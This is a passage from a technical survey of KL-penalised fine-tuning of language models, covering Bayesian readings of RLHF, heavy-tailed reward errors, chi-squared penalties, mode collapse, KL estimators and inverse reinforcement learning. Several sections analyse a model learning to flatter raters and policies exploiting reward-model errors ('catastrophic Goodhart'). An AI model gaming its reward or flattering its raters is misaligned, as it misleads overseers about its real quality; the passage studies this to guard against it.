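In some cases exp(r) is the probability of a real event. For example, Korbak and colleagues consider a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the target is exactly the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Smaller values of β are harder to justify. Setting β = 0.02 raises the likelihood to the 50th power, as if 50 independent judges had each read the text and found it inoffensive.

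Rewards learned from comparisons don't have this meaning at any β. In the example with three replies, we can condition the reference model on a real event, namely that a judge prefers its reply to the second reply. The Bradley–Terry model gives this event a probability of 0.27 for the first reply, 0.5 for the second and 0.88 for the third. Bayes' rule then gives posterior probabilities of about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12, whereas the target at β = 1 has 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. The target is much further from the reference model because exp(r) keeps growing with the reward, while the probability of winning a comparison levels off at 1.

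The two calculations agree if the competing reply is far better than all three, because σ(d) is close to exp(d) when d is very negative. The target at β = 1 is therefore what the reference model writes on the rare occasions when a judge prefers its reply to a nearly unbeatable one. At β = 0.5, the reply has to win two such comparisons. Nobody runs these comparisons, so the "evidence" is a way of stating what the developer wants. The optimality variable played the same role for an agent choosing its own actions.

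So the data don't determine β. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood determines how far the posterior moves from the prior, but here the developer sets this by choosing β, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on such settings. As in Levine's model, the spread of the resulting distribution also doesn't measure uncertainty about which action is best.

Korbak and colleagues have another argument for preferring their description. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty leads to degenerate text, while generative distributional control, which minimises the forward KL divergence from a similar target, works about as well as RLHF although it isn't reinforcement learning. They infer that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence, and that maximising reward is incidental. These results do show that minimising a divergence from a well-chosen target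 is enough to get good results. But the penalty can also be justified without the optimality variable, as a way to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. That reasoning leads to the same objective and the same optimum, so the mathematics doesn't favour either description.

### Conditioning a predictor on good text

Describing fine-tuning as Bayesian inference matters more for predicting what a fine-tuned model will be like. Before fine-tuning, a language model is a text predictor. Some alignment researchers hope that RLHF only conditions this predictor, so that the fine-tuned model is still a predictor, but of a certain kind of text. They think a predictor might be easier to make safe than an agent that pursues reward.

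Even if that is right, the developer has to know what the model is being conditioned on. This is clear when the reward is for images that contain a cat, but less so when it is for replies that raters find helpful. Text that scores well could come from a helpful assistant, from one that pretends to be helpful, or from a writer who has learned what raters like to hear. Suppose that 90% of the reference model's replies resemble those of a careful expert and 10% those of a flatterer. Raters approve of each expert reply with probability 0.3 and each flatterer reply with probability 0.9. If the reward is the log of these probabilities, the flatterer's share of the target distribution is 25% at β = 1, 50% at β = 0.5 and over 99.9% at β = 0.1. With a weak penalty, the target therefore consists almost entirely of the flatterer's replies, even though most of the reference model's replies resemble the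 expert's.

Basing rewards on explicit probability estimates, as in this example, at least makes the condition clear. Bounding the reward above and below also limits how far the target can move from the reference model. Neither measure determines how the trained network behaves on prompts not used in training.

Researchers disagree about whether staying close to the reference model is desirable in itself. Closeness to human text guards against optimising for bad judgements if people will never be able to judge reliably whether a complex answer is true. If people will eventually be able to do this, the penalty looks more like a temporary aid that keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing faster than developers can update the reward model. A system that has to act in the world may also do better by choosing the best action than by imitating a distribution.

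Developers can make conditioning literal by labelling text before the model learns from it. In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) reports training models from the start on internet text together with scores for how well each passage fits human preferences, so the scores are observed data. The model learns what high-scoring text looks like, and a developer can then request such text by supplying a high score. Of the methods Korbak compared for using feedback during this initial training, this one gave the best alignment and the most resistance to adversarial prompts. Using feedback from the start also tended to work better than using it only during fine-tuning. The source of good text is still ambiguous, since a flatterer's passages could also have high scores.

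### Heavy-tailed errors

All of this takes the reward as given, but developers add the KL penalty largely because they expect the reward model to make mistakes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when the penalty is enough to contain those mistakes. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a reply and X is the reward model's error. The answer depends on how often the reference model produces replies for which X is extreme.

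A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the measured reward U is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε. To construct it, they pick a threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) log(c/(t Pr(U > t))), which shrinks to zero as t grows because the tail is heavy.

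For example, let c = 10, and suppose the probability that the reward exceeds t is 1/t³ for a heavy tail and e⁻ᵗ for a light one. The policy gains about 15 points of average reward with the heavy tail and 10 with the light one, whichever threshold it uses.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
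| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

When the reward has a heavy tail, the policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time but very rarely gives a reply with an enormous reward. Kwa and colleagues show that a language model can implement such a policy exactly, because adding a word to a text is deterministic and the reward depends only on the finished text.

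If true quality V is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can raise its average only slightly. A policy of this kind can therefore have an arbitrarily high measured reward and be no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The Bayesian description also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because Z is then infinite at every β and the target distribution doesn't exist. The KL-penalised objective has no maximum, since there is always a policy with a higher reward and a smaller penalty.

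Conditioning directly on a high score doesn't help. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error in the score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavy tail, the average quality of replies that score above a threshold approaches the reference model's average as the threshold rises. Suppose quality contributes at most 3 points to a score, and a bug in the reward model adds 100 points to one reply in a thousand at random. Only replies that received the extra points can score above 50, so a score above 50 is no evidence of quality.

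If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty instead raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on replies within one standard deviation of average quality. These errors are light-tailed and average zero, but the very highest scores still go to middling replies, because only those replies have errors large enough to push their scores that high.

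### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, in two of the three tests. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a language model's replies.

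Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own texts, but the Llama model would almost never write it (its log probability was about −1,340). Using this sequence 1% of the time would add about 0.02 to the average reward at a KL divergence of 13.35. The same divergence would allow picking the best-scoring reply out of roughly 600,000 ordinary samples. The sequences that the search found therefore did not provide the large reward gain at a small KL divergence that the theorem describes.

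These tests covered two modest reward models and a tiny fraction of possible texts. They also measured the tail of the reward, which suggests but doesn't establish what the tail of the error looks like. A model with a limited text length can't strictly have a heavy-tailed reward, because it can produce only finitely many texts and one of them has the highest score. The theorem is still a useful approximation if rare texts have high enough scores. But training would have to find those texts, and a model that learns from its own samples will rarely generate a reply with a probability of one in a trillion.

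Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary KL-penalised training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence than to find a nearly unchanged policy with an enormous reward. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value, because making rare exploits more extreme can then be the easiest way to raise the score. A bounded reward would rule out the catastrophe but might not match the goal. For example, clipping a trading system's rewards would penalise all losses beyond the limit equally, however large they were.

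The light tails in these tests don't explain why true quality fell in earlier experiments by Leo Gao and others when a policy optimised a reward model too hard. That shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, so that the replies with the most inflated scores are also bad ones. In that case a KL penalty can fail even without a heavy tail.

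### Stronger penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study this more ordinary kind of failure. Rewards are bounded in their setting, and errors arise because the comparisons contain few or no examples of some replies. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak for such replies and propose adding the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2$$

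Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes raising the probability of a rare reply by a large factor. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the optimum under a KL penalty can multiply a reply's probability by as much as e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With the chi-squared term the limit is about 11, up to a constant. There is also a statistical reason to use this divergence, which is that it limits how much the reward model's error can grow as the policy changes. The error on another policy's replies is at most about √(1 + D_χ²) times the error on the reference model's replies.

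χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. The logarithm corresponds to a KL penalty. χPO keeps this penalty so that every reply retains some probability and DPO's derivation still works.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four replies. In one version, a familiar reply has a reference probability of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. A poor reply has probability 0.4 and reward 0. Two rare replies have probability 0.05 each, one with a true reward of 1 and the other with 0. Neither rare reply appears in the comparisons, and the reward model wrongly scores the worse one above the better one.

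| Policy, at β = 0.1 | Familiar reply | Rare bad reply | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| KL penalty | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| KL and chi-squared penalties | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The gap is smaller when each method uses its best value of β, with a true reward of about 0.34 for the KL penalty and 0.37 for the combination. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every β. They also prove that, given enough data, χPO will do nearly as well as any policy whose replies the comparisons cover well. This guarantee assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy, and the data it requires grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The best β also depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know.

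The chi-squared penalty helps with many heavy tails too. In the example with a tail of 1/t³, moving 0.1% of the probability above a threshold of 10,000 gives a KL divergence of only 0.020 but a chi-squared divergence of about 500,000. More generally, if the reward has finite variance under the reference model, a small chi-squared divergence allows only a small change in average reward. This guarantee does not hold for heavy-tailed distributions with infinite variance.

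A stronger penalty can also be too cautious when the reward model is right about a rare, excellent reply. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) therefore adjusts the penalty to each prompt. The method generates a batch of candidate replies, examines how the scores are distributed near the top, and chooses among the candidates with a rule between the exponential weights of the KL penalty and the roughly linear weights of the chi-squared penalty. The rule stays close to exponential if high scores are scarce and becomes more cautious if many candidates score near the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call the second case "heavy-tailed", but their scores are bounded, so this isn't the condition in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. *Best-of-Tails* reports improvements over fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences, for several combinations of language model and reward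 model.

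## Does training reach the target distribution, and what other methods aim at it?

The target distribution is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, but a training run only takes a limited number of noisy steps towards it. Several studies since 2023 have found that reinforcement learning improves a language model's replies but makes them less varied. This effect, known as mode collapse, suggests that something goes wrong along the way. The loss of variety matters when a problem has several good answers, and it also matters during training, because a model that no longer produces alternatives can't discover better ones.

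If a trained model's replies lack diversity, either training failed to reach a diverse target distribution or the target itself isn't diverse. Much of the evidence comes from tasks where a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The usual algorithm is GRPO, which samples a group of replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

### Blaming the direction of the KL divergence

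Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame the reverse KL divergence, which tolerates a policy that misses some of the target's peaks. Their derivation starts from the maximum-entropy objective, which, with an entropy weight of α, amounts to minimising:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^*), \qquad p^*(y) \propto \exp(r(y)/\alpha)$$

The paper treats GRPO as the case where α approaches zero, since GRPO has no entropy bonus. The paper concludes that the policy settles on the first good solution it finds because the divergence is taken in the reverse direction.

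The last step weakens this argument. As α approaches zero, p* concentrates all its probability on the highest-scoring solution or solutions. If there is only one, a policy that matched p* perfectly would have no diversity, whichever direction of the divergence it minimised.

Distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO) adds a term to the GRPO loss. For each prompt, the algorithm samples eight replies and gives each a target share proportional to exp(r/α). It then calculates each reply's share under the policy from the average log probability per word, so that long replies aren't at a disadvantage. The extra term is the average squared difference between the two sets of shares. In a group of four replies, two correct and two wrong, the target shares at α = 1 are 37% for each correct reply and 13% for each wrong one. The term therefore penalises a policy that strongly favours one correct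 reply over the other.

Li and colleagues present this as an approximation to the forward KL divergence. But a squared difference is the same whichever distribution comes first, so the method doesn't test the effect of the divergence's direction. Also, the group contains only replies that the policy generated, so the term can't protect a solution that the policy has stopped producing.

Li and colleagues tested DMPO on ten hard optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The score compares each solution with that of a conventional solver. When the problems were presented as images, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 43.1% after DMPO and 38.4% after GRPO. On a text version, the scores were 43.9% and 40.1%. These scores measure the quality of solutions and are weak evidence of their variety. Li and colleagues also report that the policy trained with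 DMPO had lower entropy than the one trained with GRPO. They call this "structured diversity", but it is at best indirect evidence that DMPO prevents collapse.

### Blaming the target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that a language model is flexible enough to represent many peaks, so perfect optimisation in either direction would end at the target. They then ask what that target looks like. The constant Z cancels when one compares two replies:

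$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model finds two replies equally likely, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the target makes the better reply about 10⁴³ times more probable than the other. If the rewards are equal, the target keeps the reference model's ratio at every β, so a correct solution that was 15 times rarer than another correct one remains 15 times rarer. *SAGE* (2026) similarly argues that training tends to neglect correct but unusual lines of reasoning because it multiplies the reference probabilities.

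When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β determines which reply is preferred. In one simulation, a reply with reward 0.75 had a reference log probability of −4.05, and a reply with reward 1 had −5.95. Under the formula, the preference should switch at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained policy's preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

Reversing the KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a penalty of β KL(π_ref ‖ π), the optimum is:

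$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant larger than every reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded replies again keep their old ratio. In the earlier example of three replies with rewards 0, 1 and 3, this target at β = 1 is 0.23, 0.12 and 0.65, compared with 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42 under the usual penalty. The supposedly "mass-covering" penalty gives the more concentrated result here.

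The title *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* claims more than the paper's mathematics shows. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target can have several peaks if β is suitable. They claim that common settings produce a target dominated by one kind of reply, either because the penalty is weak and rewards vary, or because correct replies have equal rewards but very unequal reference probabilities. In the 2026 conference abstract, they add that the objective induces collapse whatever algorithm optimises it, but this conclusion also depends on those settings.

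If correct replies all receive the same reward, the target distribution also keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model. This explains why training doesn't make rare correct solutions more common relative to other correct ones, but not why they would become rarer.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to a more basic cause, maximising expected reward at all. On this account, a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, which favours rare outcomes. Without a KL penalty, the policy then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so two outcomes worth 1 and 2 would have probabilities of one third and two thirds. This explanation is compatible with that of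 GX-Chen and colleagues, since both attribute the collapse to the objective.

### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good replies have the same probability under the target. Within each batch, the algorithm finds the replies above a reward threshold and picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, called the anchor z. Every other good reply y then receives the reward:

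$$r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The change in reward can be tiny. At β = 0.01, a correct reply that is 15 times rarer than the anchor gets a reward of 1.027 instead of 1.

In one test, a model with 3 billion parameters had to output 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, mostly 1, which the original model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. Since MARA changes only the rewards, this result supports the view that the target distribution matters.

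But the ordinary target can't fully explain the collapse. It has the same ratio of 1s to 2s as the original model, so it predicts complete collapse only if the original model almost never wrote 2. Any run that settled on 2 also moved the ratio in the wrong direction.

The training procedure may account for the rest. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per reply, each step of basic policy-gradient training changes a reply's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose the policy writes 1 with probability 0.36, 2 with probability 0.24 and something invalid otherwise, and that valid replies earn a reward of 1 and invalid ones 0. The average reward is then 0.6, so the score for 1 rises by 0.144 per unit of step size and the score for 2 by 0.096. The policy increasingly favours 1 over 2 although both are equally good, and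 a weak KL penalty does little to correct this. In some runs, random sampling could make 2 the more common answer early in training.

A second test used a chat model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on open-ended requests. The original model gave 4.01 distinct kinds of reply on average, compared with 3.96 after GRPO, 4.14 after MARA with the usual penalty and 4.62 after MARA with the reversed penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, and only the last result differed from the original model by more than that. A measure of diversity in meaning fell under every method while diversity in wording rose, so whether training reduces diversity depends partly on how it is measured.

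### Telling the explanations apart

An experimenter could test whether training reaches the target by comparing the log probability ratio of pairs of replies after training with the ratio that the formula predicts. If the two agree, the policy has reached the target, and any collapse comes from the target itself. If the policy is much more uneven than predicted, the collapse comes from the training procedure.

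Testing whether the direction of the KL divergence matters would require an experiment that keeps the target fixed and changes only the divergence that training minimises. Comparing penalties isn't enough, because changing the penalty also changes the target. For example, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse KL penalty worked better than a forward one for mathematics on a small model, and suggests that the forward penalty kept entropy higher than was useful. The comparison doesn't show whether the difference came from the target or from how training approached it.

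When a policy has several peaks, minimising the "mode-seeking" reverse KL divergence can preserve more of what the model already knew than minimising the forward KL divergence, contrary to the usual intuition. Lambert describes an experiment by Chen and others in which supervised training, which minimises the forward divergence, pulled probability away from an old peak to cover a new one. Reinforcement learning, which is mode-seeking, moved a different peak towards the new target and left the old one alone.

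The target explanation is the better supported of the two so far. Simulations confirm its exact predictions, and changing the target reduced collapse without changing the direction of the penalty. The runs that collapsed completely onto one of two equally good answers still need an explanation based on how training proceeds.

### What the KL estimator changes

Training may also fail to reach the target because the code doesn't optimise the intended objective. Calculating the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over all possible replies, so developers estimate it from the words in sampled replies. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimators. With ρ as the reference model's probability of a sampled word divided by the policy's, they are:

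$$K_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

Both estimates have the right average, but their gradients can still be wrong. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each word and how often the policy samples that word, and the correct gradient includes both effects. Developers usually include only the change in sampling, by subtracting the estimate from the reward, or only the change in the estimate, by adding it to the loss.

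For example, suppose the policy uses two words with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, while the reference model gives each 0.5. Both estimators average 0.193, the true reverse KL divergence. The true gradient with respect to the log odds of the first word is 0.222. Because this gradient is positive, training will make the first word less likely, which moves the policy towards the reference model.

| Estimator and position | Average gradient in the example | Training in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
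|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.222 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.078 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.300 | Stable |

K1 in the loss adds noise but has no effect on average. In this example, K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference model. The K3 estimate is larger for the second word, which the policy already uses too rarely, so the penalty makes it use that word even less.

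GRPO popularized putting K3 in the loss. The gradient of this term is that of the forward KL divergence for each word, so GRPO in this form doesn't aim at the exponential target, even if the penalty was meant to be a reverse KL. This also complicates Li and colleagues' account, because a penalty in the "mass-covering" direction is already common in practice.

Shah and colleagues compared the two stable versions, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, by training two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward gave better results for both models. The relative improvement for the Qwen model was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college-level science questions, which were not part of the training. For the Llama model, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

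Large training runs commonly use replies from an older copy of the policy, and none of the four versions has the correct gradient in that case. The same two versions were still stable there, and K1 in the reward again scored higher.

### Other training objectives

Minimising the forward KL divergence from the target amounts to supervised training on samples from the target. Those samples are hard to draw, so practical methods approximate them. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret STaR and RAFT as such approximations. Both methods generate replies, keep those with high rewards and train the model to imitate them. DMPO is a looser approximation that matches probabilities within each group of replies. On six mathematics benchmarks, DMPO averaged 44.5% and GRPO 42.5%. In a separate test on the optimisation problems, the matching term without the GRPO loss scored 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO alone,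 so the improvement depended on combining them.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, use an objective from generative flow networks, a class of models that learn to produce objects in proportion to a reward. A small extra network learns an estimate of log Z for each prompt, and training minimises the square of:

$$\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

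If this expression is zero for every reply, the policy equals the target. In the three-reply example at β = 1, with the correct Z, its starting values are 0.87, −0.13 and −2.13. Training therefore lowers the probability of the first reply and raises that of the third most strongly.

The full FlowRL method changes this objective to keep training stable, rescaling the rewards within each group and dividing each log probability by the length of the reply. These changes also alter the target distribution. When the modified expression is zero, the log ratio between the policy and the reference model is proportional to the reply's length, so a given difference in reward has a much larger effect on long replies.

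Zhu and colleagues report that FlowRL improves on GRPO by an average of 10.0% and on PPO by 5.1% in mathematics, and that it produces more diverse solutions. If the diversity result holds, it is evidence against blaming low diversity on the direction of the KL divergence, because FlowRL still minimises the reverse divergence. However, in Li and colleagues' mathematics comparison, which used a different starting model, FlowRL averaged 40.2% and GRPO 42.5%.

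### Sampling from the target

Sequential Monte Carlo can also approximate the target without changing the language model. Each particle is a partial text, which is hard to judge before it is finished. In 2024, Zhao and others addressed this with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which uses a learned "twist" function to guide the generation of text that must satisfy a constraint. According to Hwang and colleagues, such methods need the model's probabilities for each possible next word, which commercial interfaces often don't provide.

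Hwang and colleagues' *Agentic Monte Carlo* removes this requirement by sampling whole actions from the fixed model. The network that predicts future reward, V, learns from the model's runs on practice tasks. After each action, the algorithm multiplies that copy's weight by:

$$\exp(V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}) + r(s_{t-1})/\beta)$$

At chosen steps, it draws a new set of copies in proportion to these weights and resets the weights to equal values. At the end, it returns the run with the highest total reward, or the one with the highest weight if the reward isn't available.

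Suppose two copies start with equal weights and have earned no reward yet. If V rises by 0.3 for one and falls by 0.3 for the other, their weights change by factors of 1.35 and 0.74. The copy whose V rose will then fill about 65% of the places in the next set.

If V were exact, the weighted set of runs would approach the target distribution as the number of copies grew. Returning only the best run favours high rewards more strongly than the target does, so the method's success against GRPO on agent tasks is evidence that the search works, but not that its output follows the target distribution.

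### Reasoning as a latent variable

In all these methods, the policy or sampler tries to match a distribution that depends on a reward. A different use of variational inference treats the model's written reasoning as the unknown. Let x be a question, y the correct answer and z a chain of reasoning. The probability of the correct answer is then:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid x)$$

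The sum covers every possible chain of reasoning, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, maximise an ELBO instead:

$$\log p(y \mid x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}[\log p(y \mid z,x)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z) \,\|\, p(z \mid x))$$

The first term rewards reasoning that makes the known answer likely, and the second keeps the reasoning close to what the model would write from the question alone. The method needs a correct answer for each question but no program to check the model's own answers, so it can extend to subjects where the same answer has many valid forms.

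Earlier methods sample reasoning from the question alone, which makes the second term zero but wastes samples on hard questions. Suppose a useful line of reasoning has probability 0.1 and leads to the correct answer 90% of the time, while all other reasoning does so 1% of the time. The log probability of the answer is −2.31, but the ELBO with question-only sampling is −4.16. Sampling from the true posterior, where the useful reasoning has probability 0.91, would raise the ELBO to −2.31.

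Wen and colleagues approximate that posterior by giving the same model the question and the answer and asking it to write the reasoning. Training only on these samples would create another problem, because the model won't have the answer when someone uses it. They therefore define q by averaging the model's word probabilities with and without the answer. If we treat the reasoning in the example as a single choice, sampling from this average gives the useful reasoning about half the time, and the ELBO is −2.86.

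For each training example, the algorithm picks one of the two distributions at random, because mixing them at every word would be slow. It generates the reasoning from that distribution and reweights the result to correct for the difference from q. GRPO then optimises the first term of the ELBO, using log p(y | z, x) as the reward. The exponential of this reward is the probability of the recorded answer, which is real data, so the Bayesian interpretation is more literal than in ordinary RLHF.

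However, the reward doesn't guarantee good reasoning, because a chain that simply states the answer would also make the answer likely. Only the KL term discourages such a chain, because the model would seldom write it from the question alone. On tests of mathematical and general reasoning, Wen and colleagues report a 12.4% improvement over the original model and 2.3% over the best existing method without a verifier. Simpler methods could therefore already achieve most of the improvement over the original model.

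## How is a reward function inferred from behaviour, and what can behaviour not settle?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. The analyst usually knows the environment but has to assume a behavioural model, which is a rule for how the agent's reward function produces its actions. Boltzmann rationality is one such model.

Most of the known limits of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) matter mainly when the goal is to learn what a person values, because that requires the correct reward function. An engineer who only wants a machine to copy an expert can use a wrong reward function, provided it leads to the right actions.

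### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues wanted to learn how taxi drivers choose their routes (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2008). They described each trajectory ζ by feature counts $f_\zeta$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assumed that its reward is a weighted sum of these counts, θ·$f_\zeta$, with unknown weights θ.

An earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng looked for behaviour with the same average feature counts as the expert's, but many distributions over trajectories satisfy this. Suppose three routes have 0, 1 and 3 left turns, and the observed drivers average 0.5 per trip. Splitting trips evenly between the first two routes gives this average. So does taking the route without turns on five trips out of six and the one with three turns on the rest. Ziebart and colleagues pick the matching distribution with the highest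 entropy, because it adds no preferences beyond those that the feature counts require. In a deterministic environment, it is:

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

This has the same form as the posterior over trajectories in control as inference, except that the reward is now unknown and the trajectories are data. Choosing the highest-entropy match turns out to be the same as choosing the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable. The gradient of the average log probability is:

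$$\nabla_\theta = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

The first term is the average feature count in the data and the second is the average under the model. With a weight of 0 on left turns, the three routes are equally likely and the model's average is 1.33 left turns, so the gradient is 0.5 − 1.33 = −0.83 and the weight falls. It stops changing at −0.75, where the routes have probabilities of 63%, 30% and 7% and the model's average is also 0.5.

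Once the averages match, the model earns the same expected reward as the drivers under any weights. For example, a car that followed the model would make as many left turns on average as the drivers do, whether or not they enjoy them. This guarantee is useful for imitation, but it means that successful imitation is weak evidence that the weights are right.

On a real road network, Ziebart and colleagues use backward messages from the destination to compute the probability of each turn at each junction. They then work forwards from the start with these probabilities to compute each road's expected use under the model. For random environments, they multiply each trajectory's probability by its transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. Ziebart's later causal-entropy version removes the optimism this approximation causes. Gleave and Toyer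 (2022) call that version the most popular form of IRL at the time in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

The taxi data covered 25 drivers in Pittsburgh and more than 100,000 miles. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the weights of 22 features to a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route matched 78.8% of the driver's route by distance. The fastest route matched 72.4%, and routes predicted by the best alternative learning method, which applies the Boltzmann formula separately at each junction, matched 77.7%.

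The two probabilistic models differ even when all routes are equally good. If two of three equally good routes share their first road, the junction-by-junction model gives those two a probability of 25% each and the other 50%, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives all three the same probability. The same trips can therefore imply different rewards under the two models. The experiment supports the maximum-entropy model as a predictor, but it didn't test whether drivers dislike turns as much as the weights imply.

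### Bayesian IRL

Maximum-entropy IRL returns a single set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the evidence is usually too thin for one answer and compute a posterior over reward functions instead. It combines a prior P(R) with a Boltzmann likelihood for each observed choice of action $a_i$ in state $s_i$:

$$P(R \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(R) \prod_i \frac{\exp(\alpha\, Q^*(s_i,a_i;R))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\alpha\, Q^*(s_i,a';R))}$$

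Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy and is trying to earn reward rather than experimenting. The prior can encode knowledge about the task. If most states probably have no reward, a Laplace distribution concentrated near zero is suitable. For a task with a few goals, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior with peaks at high and low rewards.

Their own formula treats the denominator of the likelihood as a constant, although it depends on R. Taken literally, the formula would favour reward functions that add a bonus to every state, even though the bonus doesn't change any prediction. The examples below keep the denominator.

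Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from this posterior with a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm called PolicyWalk:

1. It starts at a random point on a grid of reward functions and computes the best policy there.
2. It proposes a neighbouring reward function.
3. It checks whether the current policy is still optimal under the proposal. If not, a few steps of a standard planning algorithm usually repair it.
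4. It accepts or rejects the proposal using the usual ratio of posterior probabilities.

Step 3 avoids solving the whole decision problem for every proposal. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the average of the samples was closer to the true reward function than the estimate from an earlier algorithm by Ng and Stuart Russell. The demonstrators were simulated, near-optimal agents, so the tests provide little evidence about inferring rewards from human behaviour. Later work speeds up the inference with variational approximations or better samplers. The sampler in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) scales better than PolicyWalk and also handles continuous states.

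### One update, worked through

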